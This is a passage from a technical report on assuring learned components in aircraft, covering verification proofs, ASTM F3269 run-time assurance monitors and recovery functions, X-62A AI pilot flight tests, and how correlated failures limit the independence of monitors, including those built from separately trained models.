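Here f is the network, x is a known input, and l and u are the lowest and highest outputs the engineer will accept for inputs near x. For the runway finder, x could be an image that a person has labelled, and the region could contain every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x by at most one brightness step.

Such a proof establishes that the answer stays the same, but not that the network bases it on the right features of the image. Suppose again that the network has learned to find the runway lights instead of the runway itself. The lights remain visible after a change of one brightness step, so a verifier could prove stability around every test image. The network would still fail at an airport whose lights were out. The proof wouldn't cover that case, because switching off the lights changes many pixels by far more than one step.

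### Specifications from scene and sensor models

One response is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. A network in the competition steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers put a second network in front of it that generates an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network turns these numbers into steering commands, so engineers can state properties in terms of where the aircraft is. Nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind.

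The resulting proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway, for example, the proofs do not cover one. The generator uses two numbers to represent all variation in light, weather and markings. Checking it requires statistically comparing its images with real ones.

Modelling camera movement from the geometry of the scene is more faithful, but the proofs cover a much smaller range of movement. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to calculate how each pixel changes as an indoor camera moves. Verifiers proved 93 of 100 properties, but only for movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres a second travels that far in about a seventh of a microsecond.

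*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving properties of the software that uses the perception network's output, while leaving the network itself largely unproved. The network would produce an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions and uncertainties. A written contract would state what the network assumes and what its output should satisfy. The paper acknowledges that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions still affect the description, and that a contract does not itself guarantee that the output will satisfy it.

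The reply is partly right, because scene models make it possible to state useful properties without a definition of a runway. But those properties rely on the assumption that the scene model matches the world, and only measurement can support that assumption.

### Unintended function inside and outside the region

A proof rules out any violation of the stated property inside the region, however rare. A random test can easily miss the altitude network's false alerts, but a verifier finds them regardless of how often the aircraft flies with the gear down. Cofer describes a similar result for a Boeing collision avoidance network. A verifier proved that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

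The proof covers only properties that somebody thought to state. Unlike a complete reference, a short list of properties does not specify the right output for every input, so a network can satisfy all of them and still do something that no requirement asked for.

A proof gives no information about inputs outside the region it covers. Suppose a developer adds a third neuron to the altitude network, `n3 = max(0, d - 6)`. It is zero up to 600 feet, so the proof for that region remains valid whatever weight the neuron has in the score. Above 600 feet, the neuron could switch the alert on or off, depending on that weight.

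For the altitude network, a line of ordinary, traceable code can check in flight whether the distance is within the proved region. The runway finder has no comparable check, because its proved regions are tiny neighbourhoods around test images and a camera in service will almost never produce an image inside one. Its proofs instead serve as a sample. If the network is stable around 95 per cent of representative test images, it is probably stable around a similar share of new ones. Like any other statistical claim, this depends on the test images being representative.

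## Operational containment by run-time assurance

One line of ordinary code can stop the altitude network's false alerts:

```
alert = alert && gear_up;   /* SYS-1 */
```

With the gear down, the alert now stays off whatever score the network computes. The developer does not need to prove anything about the weights or know that the fault exists. This is operational containment, which limits a component's effects so that its errors cannot cause the hazard. The line does not fix the missed alerts between 300 and 310 feet with the gear up, because blocking a wrong output does not produce the right one. A component that must keep working, such as one that steers an aircraft, therefore needs a trusted backup that can take over.

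Run-time assurance is an architecture for operational containment. An untrusted function controls the aircraft while a trusted monitor checks how close the aircraft is to a safety limit. When the limit is near, the monitor hands control to a trusted recovery function.

### From Simplex to run-time assurance

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace run-time assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems safely while they run. In 2001 Sha applied it to aerospace, using a simple, well-assured controller to protect a more capable one that engineers could not fully verify. Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called the approach run-time assurance in 2013.

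A state is recoverable if the recovery function, starting there, can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. At each check, the monitor leaves the untrusted function in control only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever that function does in between. Otherwise the monitor switches to the recovery function while recovery is still possible. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore never breaks its limits.

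This argument relies on facts about the aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function, but not about the untrusted function, which could be a neural network, a human pilot or a program bought without its source code. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

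### The components of ASTM F3269

ASTM International published a standard for this architecture in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance", the conventional approach in which each piece of software needs its own evidence. The untrusted function, which ASTM calls the complex function, does not need DO-178C records. ASTM suggests that it could even be a car part with a long service history.

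The table applies the standard's components to an aircraft that taxies along a runway while a neural network steers it from camera images.

| Component | What it does | On the taxiing aircraft | Needs the full assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task | The network estimates the distance from the centreline, and the steering follows | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other components can trust | Compares satellite positions with inertial measurements | Yes |
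| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function should have control | Selects recovery when the aircraft is too far from the centreline | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of the selected function and no other | Sends either the network's commands or the recovery function's | Yes |
| Recovery function | Issues commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state | Brakes to a halt | Yes |

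The input manager can compare separate measurements with a known model of how the aircraft moves. If the satellite receiver shows a sideways jump of five metres in a tenth of a second but the inertial sensors register no acceleration, the position is probably wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, report that the drafters also considered sending the complex function's output through the input manager, because a corrupt value could otherwise disrupt the monitor.

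The safety monitor can watch the aircraft, the complex function or both. Watching the aircraft is usually simpler, because the monitor needs only the aircraft's position and speed and does not have to check whether the network has read an image correctly. Monitors that do check the output raise separate questions about independence. Several monitors may trigger different recoveries at the same moment, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a descent to avoid another aircraft. The developer must then set clear priorities so that the switch receives a single selection. Shield AI (2025), which makes an AI pilot called Hivemind, says it is developing a system of this kind to comply with F3269-21.

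The recovery function may perform worse than the complex function, but it has to work wherever the complex function operates. It can take over temporarily and then return control to the complex function, or it can end the flight. ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function.

ASTM leaves the assurance level of the trusted components to the safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the task would need level A, the trusted components that contain it need level A too. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the monitor in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, and add that most of the certification work falls on the monitor and the switching logic. The developer must therefore still trace the monitor's code to its requirements.

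For every condition in which the network is to operate, the developer also needs a trusted monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a trusted recovery function that can deal with it. For example, if the taxiing aircraft's monitor depends on satellite signals, which are unreliable near the terminal, the developer must either add another monitor for that area or prevent the network from steering there.

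F3269 is attractive partly because it lets a developer replace the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. Retraining the network does not alter the monitor or the recovery function, so the argument for containment still holds. But the new network may reach the limit more often than the old one, so its performance is worth testing again.

An FAA software specialist contributed an example in which the complex function is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function intervenes, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot. EASA's current proposal would not allow such a system because it excludes learning in service.

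However, an example in a standard does not show that an authority has approved the approach. ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) notes that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions when ASTM wrote the standard. Authorities may not give credit for containment even if it works.

### Where the monitor must trip

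Suppose the taxiing aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and can drift sideways at up to 1 metre a second. The monitor takes up to 0.2 seconds to detect a problem, recovery takes another 3 seconds, and the measured position may be wrong by 0.5 metres. In the worst case, the aircraft drifts at full speed until recovery is complete, and the sensor has understated its distance from the centreline all along. The monitor has to trip early enough to leave room for both:

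```
trip point = limit - sideways speed * (detection + recovery) - sensor error
           = 8 - 1 * (0.2 + 3) - 0.5
           = 4.3 metres
```

When the monitor reads 4.3 metres, the aircraft may be at 4.8, and it can drift another 3.2 before recovery ends, which takes it exactly to the 8-metre limit. ASTM's 2017 edition calculated its threshold the same way, by adding the delays in processing sensor data, making the decision, starting the recovery and completing it. It also allowed for a safety buffer.

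At 2 metres a second, the trip point falls to 1.1 metres. An aircraft that normally wanders 1.5 metres to either side would then trip the monitor again and again without ever coming near the edge. Slower detection makes this worse:

| Sideways speed | Trip point with 0.2 s detection | Trip point with 1 s detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 5.9 m | 5.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 4.3 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.1 m | None |

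In the last case the formula gives −0.5 metres, so the aircraft could exceed the limit even if the monitor tripped while the aircraft was on the centreline. A detection time of 1 second is realistic. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor that typically runs once or ten times a second, and at the slower rate it can take a second to detect a problem.

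The formula is conservative because it uses the full sideways speed for the whole recovery. If the developer can show that the sideways speed falls steadily to zero over the 3 seconds, the aircraft drifts half as far, and the trip point at 2 metres a second rises from 1.1 to 4.1 metres. That evidence would have to cover a wet runway and worn tyres.

ASTM also permits a threshold that changes during operation. A monitor that measures a sideways speed of 0.25 metres a second could trip as late as 6.7 metres. The monitor would then depend on a second measurement, and the developer would have to allow for the network steering harder just before the switch.

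The maximum sideways speed has to come from the aircraft's physical limits or from a trusted component that enforces it. If engineers found it by watching the network in tests, the calculation would depend on the network continuing to behave as it did then, and containment is meant to avoid that dependence. At a ground speed of 10 metres a second, for example, an aircraft pointing 5.7 degrees away from the runway direction moves sideways at 1 metre a second. A trusted limiter that holds ground speed to 5 metres a second halves the sideways speed at that angle and moves the trip point out to 5.9 metres.

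He and colleagues studied the choice of limit in a flight simulator, using a network that estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed from the centreline by more than the limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, and about half did at 40 feet. All of them succeeded with a very large limit, although the aircraft might have left the runway. At 40 feet, runs that started to the left of the centreline went much better than those that started to the right. This difference may be due to a gap in the training data or a badly placed camera, so records of when the monitor trips can also help developers find faults in the network.

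### A deliberately bad taxiing network

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) tested the architecture with two networks he expected to fail. The Collins Aerospace team trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The work used a Boeing taxiing platform and was funded by the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

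Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The preferred one calculated it from satellite velocity measurements.
- A conventional vision program found the painted line by looking for edges and patterns. It took over when satellite data were missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the satellite monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor calculated it from acceleration when neither of the others was available.

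A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issued a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. A fourth monitor checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data. It was meant to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a temporary intervention, so the aircraft did not depend on it to stay on the runway.

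SLOW made the system much more practical. It shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway whenever the estimate was in doubt. With the monitors running, the system slowed or halted the aircraft when the badly trained networks steered it wrongly.

Cofer presented individual cases without a success rate, so the experiment shows that the design can work, but not how reliably. The defect also favoured the design, because the time of day does not affect a satellite receiver. Cofer asked whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because a satellite receiver can find the centreline without interpreting an image, but there may be no comparable alternative for recognising a pedestrian.

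He also argued that the architecture deals with unintended function, because any that remains in the network no longer affects the safety of the aircraft. This claim is narrower than the one tracing supports, since the unintended function is still there and the architecture makes it harmless only with respect to the limits that somebody chose to monitor.

A later paper by the group (Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022), cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

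### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

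Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its untrusted function is the human pilot. ASTM still uses ground collision avoidance as the first worked example in F3269-21, because the architecture is the same whether a human or a machine is flying.

Air Combat Command reports that testing, which ended in autumn 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times.

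This is good evidence that a simple recovery manoeuvre can work across a large fleet, but it does not carry over directly to a learned pilot. If the 1,670 pull-ups were independent trials, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than about one in 560. The resulting accident rate also depends on how often the system is needed:

```
accidents per hour = times per hour that recovery is needed
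                     * chance that recovery fails when needed
```

Human pilots rarely need automatic recovery, but suppose a learned pilot headed for the ground once every 100 hours. With recovery failing once in 560 attempts, the aircraft would crash about once in 56,000 hours. To reduce that to one crash in a billion hours, recovery could fail no more than once in 10 million attempts, and demonstrating that by testing would take about 30 million pull-ups without a failure.

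Testing alone therefore cannot establish extremely high reliability for either the recovery function or the network. The developer has to rely on conventional assurance of the trusted components, which is practical because they are small and traceable. Containment makes an accident much less likely than the network's error rate alone would suggest, but a lower error rate still helps because the recovery function has to intervene less often.

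### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out new flight software. AFRL reports that AI agents flew it through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests in December 2022. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that the agents came from four companies and flew over a 17-hour period.

The tests have since become more ambitious. Defence Industry Europe reports that a Lockheed Martin agent that evades missiles flew more than 100 test points. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes April 2026 flights in which AI agents used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

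These flights relied largely on a pilot for the recovery function. Test pilots on board the X-62A can disengage the AI agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). DARPA (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a modified standard F-16 that an AI agent flew in 2026, in which the pilot has a switch to change between human and AI control. This suits experiments but does not provide a recovery function for an aircraft with nobody on board.

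*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 flight tests of Guardrails, a system that automatically limited the X-62A's altitude, its g-force and how close it could come to a boundary on the map. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to violate these limits.

Guardrails predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path. In these tests the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. Checking only the current margin would not be enough. For example, an aircraft 100 feet above its minimum altitude and descending at 200 feet a second would lose about 200 feet before levelling off, even if it pulled up immediately at 4 g.

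Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, so control does not pass abruptly from one to the other:

```
command = (1 - w) * pilot's command + w * backup command
w       = exp(-b * margin)
```

The constant b sets how early the system intervenes. If b is 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup command has a weight of 5 per cent at a predicted margin of 300 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero. A pilot who turns away from the limit regains full control quickly.

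The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the g limits, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the researchers' simplified model. A larger margin or a better model could correct this. The altitude tests revealed a different flaw. When the pilot kept pushing against the limit, control shifted rapidly back and forth and the aircraft bounced gently up and down.

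The test of automatic limits therefore used a human pilot, and the flights with learned pilots relied mainly on a human to intervene. A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network, since the system's guarantee does not depend on who issues the commands. But a network might reverse its commands many times a second, which a person cannot do, so 14 test points with a human do not cover everything a network could output. The April 2026 programme came closer to testing automatic limits with a learned pilot. Kohler reports that it put a third-party AI agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. He gives no figures for how often the rules intervened or how well they worked.

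### Limits on area, speed, authority and task

Containment can be much simpler than switching between two controllers. Nagarajan and colleagues list limits on an aircraft's location, altitude, speed, flight duration, size and weight. A monitor can enforce many of these limits without any information about the network.

The German Aerospace Center limited the flight area in ALAADy, a study of low-altitude cargo delivery. The aircraft flies over unpopulated land, and a monitor ends the flight if it crosses a boundary. The aircraft may then crash, so the boundary must be far enough from the nearest houses that it comes down before reaching them. If the monitor ends the flight by removing all lift at a height of 150 metres and a speed of 40 metres a second, the aircraft falls for about 5.5 seconds and travels about 220 metres horizontally, before any allowance for wind or delay.

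Limiting authority means restricting the commands a component can give. Guardrails enforced its g limit this way, by cutting off any command outside the range from 0.2 to 4 g. A steering network could likewise have a maximum steering angle. The limiter needs no recovery function, because the network stays in control within the permitted range. But a series of small, permitted commands in the same direction can still take an aircraft off the runway, so a system that limits each command usually has to limit position too.

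A developer can also restrict the task. Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader needs only level D if it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them. Boeing (2025) and NASA demonstrated automatic taxiing from gate to runway on the basis that pilots would monitor it constantly. A person monitoring for errors needs time to respond, and ASTM's 2017 edition counts that time as part of the recovery. If the pilot of the taxiing aircraft drifting at 1 metre a second takes 2 extra seconds to react, the trip point falls from 4.3 to 2.3 metres.

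These restrictions simplify the safety argument but make the learned component less useful. A cargo aircraft confined to empty countryside cannot deliver to a city, and a system that only reads signs aloud does not free the pilot from looking at them.

### When containment fails

Containment works only under four conditions, each of which can fail in practice: engineers can express the hazard as a limit that sensors can measure, the aircraft can reach a safe state in time, the monitor's sensors are trustworthy, and frequent switching is not itself dangerous.

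The sign reader shows why the hazard must be measurable. If it controlled a pilotless aircraft and misread a "do not enter" sign, the aircraft could turn onto an active runway without tripping any monitor, because it could stay on the centreline and below its speed limit. To detect the error, a monitor would need a second source of information about what the sign said or where the controller had cleared the aircraft to go. A simple limit on the aircraft's movement does not provide that information.

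A taxiing aircraft can reach a safe state within seconds by halting, but during take-off halting soon becomes unsafe. At 70 metres a second, braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 1,225 metres. If a monitor detects a fault and triggers a halt with only 800 metres of runway left, the aircraft will run off the end. The recovery function would instead have to complete the take-off and fly the aircraft, and a program that does this is far harder to write and verify. Cofer listed the decision to reject a take-off among the problems still to be tackled.

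Collision avoidance illustrates the problem of untrustworthy sensors. Many aircraft broadcast their precise positions through a system called ADS-B. Torens and colleagues explain that a system may not base avoidance decisions on these reports alone, because they are not reliable enough and an attacker can fake them. A monitor that relied on a false position could steer towards a real aircraft to avoid one that did not exist. RTCA's standard therefore requires a second sensor to confirm each report every ten seconds. Among other checks, the two distances must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile and the altitudes to within 200 feet. Until a report is confirmed, the system may issue a caution but may not manoeuvre automatically.

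Smaller sensor errors also matter. If the taxiing aircraft's measured position is off by 3 metres instead of 0.5, the aircraft may be 7.3 metres from the centreline when the monitor reads 4.3, and 10.5 metres away by the time it recovers.

Frequent switching is hazardous if the aircraft that trips at 1.1 metres keeps halting on an active runway. Another aircraft on approach at 70 metres a second covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 79 seconds, so a few false halts could leave the halted aircraft in its path. A developer can stop rapid switching by returning control to the network only when the aircraft is well inside the trip point, for example by tripping at 4.3 metres and waiting until the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. If the trip point is too close to normal operation, false halts will still occur, and the developer has to slow the aircraft, speed up the recovery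 or train a network that steers more accurately. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

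## Independent monitors and how far their independence goes

Suppose the taxiing aircraft also has a network that detects obstacles, and the network misses a baggage cart on the centreline. The aircraft is on course and within its speed limit, so a run-time assurance monitor that checks only position and speed would not trip before the collision. Catching this error requires an independent monitor, a separate component that checks whether the network's output is correct and is designed not to fail for the same reasons as the network.

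### Ways to catch a missed obstacle

| Monitor | How it could catch the missed cart | Why it might miss the cart too |
|---|---|---|
| A second channel built differently | Another vision program examines the scene and finds the cart | Low sun hides the cart from both programs |
| Another sensor, or a map | A radar picks up an echo 60 metres ahead | The cart reflects radar weakly, and the map shows only fixed objects |
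| A detector of unfamiliar inputs | The image is unlike the training images, so the aircraft slows down | The image looks ordinary |
| The network's own confidence | The network gives its answer a low score | The network is confident and wrong |
| A human supervisor | The pilot sees the cart and brakes | The pilot is looking at something else |

The network's own confidence is the least independent of these monitors, because it comes from the same image and the same weights as the answer. It's also poorly suited to catching missed obstacles. An object detector normally scores each object it reports, so a cart it misses altogether usually has no score to check.

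Two object detectors can both report three objects in an image and still disagree about which three. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the reliability of combined detectors object by object.

Using a different sensor removes more of the shared causes of failure, but not all of them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, points out that redundant parts may still depend on the same software, communications, calibration or power supply.

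### The rate of undetected failures

A dangerous failure gets through only if the component fails and the monitor misses it:

```
undetected failures per hour = component failures per hour
                               * chance that the monitor misses,
                                 given that the component has failed
```

If the obstacle network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures, the result is one undetected failure in 100,000 hours. Now suppose a tenth of the network's failures occur in glare, where the monitor misses 60 per cent:

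```
average miss rate = 0.1 * 0.60 + 0.9 * 0.01 = 0.069
undetected rate   = 0.001 * 0.069 = 0.000069 per hour
```

That is one undetected failure in about 14,500 hours, roughly seven times the previous rate. Glare now accounts for 87 per cent of the undetected failures, so improving the monitor in other conditions would barely help.

Developers can easily overlook the words "given that the component has failed" when testing a monitor. If glare occurs in only 1 per cent of operating time and the developer tests the monitor on a representative sample of all obstacles, the monitor will miss about 1.6 per cent of them. Using that figure in the formula would understate the danger by a factor of more than four, because the network's failures are concentrated in the conditions where the monitor is weakest.

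The developer needs to know how often the monitor catches the network's actual failures, but a good network rarely fails. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures takes about 300 failures, all of them caught. If the network fails once every 1,000 hours, collecting that many takes about 300,000 hours of operation. A simulator can produce failures faster, but they may not have the same causes as failures in service.

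### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and describes its revival now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently.

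In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on the same million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent.

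This could have happened without the programmers copying from one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 per cent of the hardest tenth of inputs and never on the rest, so each fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Even if chance alone decides which of the hard inputs each program gets wrong, both fail on one input in 100,000 (a tenth of 1 per cent of 1 per cent). That is ten times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

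A second version is still useful, because a joint failure rate of one in 100,000 is a hundred times lower than the failure rate of one program alone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a way to measure how much of the expected benefit remains. If three programs each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a majority vote would fail about 0.03 per cent of the time. If the vote actually fails 0.4 per cent of the time, it achieves 62 per cent of the expected reduction in failures.

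Certifiers cannot tell from the development process how strongly a monitor's failures depend on those of the system it checks. Testing cannot measure this dependence at the low failure rates that aircraft require. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

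### Errors shared by separately trained models

Researchers have recently measured the same effect in language models, which different companies train with different code and partly different data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines two quantities that matter for a monitor that compares answers. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

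Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions, both are wrong on 4 per cent, and they give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent. Joint failure, the share of questions with at least one wrong answer on which both models are wrong, is then 25 per cent. Error agreement, the share of those joint failures on which they give the same wrong answer, is 75 per cent. A monitor that compares their answers misses three in ten of the first model's errors. If the question is whether an obstacle is present, two wrong answers always match, so at the same error rates the monitor would miss four in ten.

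Different models can make the same errors very often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Instead of voting, the other 14 models could trigger an alarm whenever any of them disagreed with the best one. This would catch at least 83 per cent of the best model's errors, because all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent of the questions. The alarm would also go off every time the best model was right and any other was wrong, and these false alarms could be hazardous on an active runway.

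*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they shared a developer or a base architecture, or were of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors. One pair from different developers, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A certifier who relied on the difference in developers as evidence that this pair was independent would have been badly mistaken.

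Monitors that read a model's internal activity still tend to share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use this activity to judge whether a claim is true. Errors were positively correlated in at least 89 per cent of 498 comparisons between pairs of models. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' ordinary answers did, almost entirely because they made fewer errors overall. Pairing models from different families hardly helped.

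In that study, a second reader exposed only a third to two fifths of the better reader's mistakes. If a monitor did no better on the obstacle network, an undetected failure would occur about once every 1,500 to 1,700 hours, compared with once every 1,000 hours without a monitor.

These results come from models answering questions in text, and a camera network paired with a radar may well do better. Two camera networks trained on images of the same airports are more like the models tested. A developer who wants credit for the second network should have to measure how often it catches the first one's errors.

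### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is valid. In the early 1990s, Littlewood had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

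Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA. For channel B, the assessor does not estimate a failure rate. The assessor estimates pB, the probability that B contains any fault at all that could make it fail when needed. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel without such faults perfect. The argument then goes as follows:

- The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
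- If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system cannot fail either.
- If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
- The system therefore fails no more often than A fails while B is imperfect.
- Whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so a hard demand for A does not make a fault in B any more likely.

The chance of system failure is therefore at most pA × pB. With two ordinary channels, an assessor would also have to add a term for how much their difficult inputs overlap, which is very hard to estimate. That term is not needed here because a perfect channel has no difficult inputs.

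Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and a doubt about the requirements may affect their view of both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C for causes common to both. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A's failure and one in 100 for B's imperfection:

```
C + pA * pB = 0.00001 + 0.001 * 0.01 = 0.00002
```

Half of the total comes from C. If better engineering reduced pA and pB to one in 10,000 each, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance sets a limit at that level for claims about common causes, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this could be a reason to distrust claims of much higher reliability.

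They apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches a component in continuous use. The rate of undetected failures is at most the component's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for mechanisms the two share, such as sensors. If the obstacle network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the limit is one undetected failure per million hours, before adding the term for shared mechanisms.

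This favours monitors simple enough to prove correct. A machine-checked proof of a short program can support a claim that the program is probably perfect. If the monitor is instead a network that catches 99.99 per cent of errors, a single observed miss shows that it is imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without the monitor. The network may still be useful, but the developer has to go back to estimating how often it misses errors when the component has failed.

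Aviation practice already allows a component to be paired with a monitor built to a higher assurance level. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft development guidelines under which a level C operating channel and a level A monitor can together form a level A system. Torens and colleagues describe a study with a level C monitor over two dissimilar level D components, and note that sharing the assurance burden this way depends on properly addressing common causes of failure.

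### A perfect monitor of the wrong property

A monitor can only be perfect with respect to the property it checks. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difficulty with two Airbus incidents.

In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 was in a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates of more than 40 degrees a second. The rates were real, but the monitor's designers had assumed that such values could only come from a faulty data bus. The monitor reset the bus, as its requirements specified, and the pilots' displays went blank for a while.

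In 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the warning system discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. If so, they gave up the monitor's independence to do it. Monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would probably have given an earlier warning with few false alarms.

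In the case of the missed baggage cart, an engineer could prove that a program brakes whenever the radar reports an object within 60 metres, but that proof would not show that the radar reports the cart. Littlewood and Rushby treat whether a property matches the real event as a matter of reliability, which varies from one situation to another. If the radar gives no usable echo for 1 per cent of the obstacles that the network misses, both will miss an obstacle at a rate of one in 100,000 hours, even when the program is perfect. The result for simple channels therefore removes doubt about the monitor's logic but not about its sensing.

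### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

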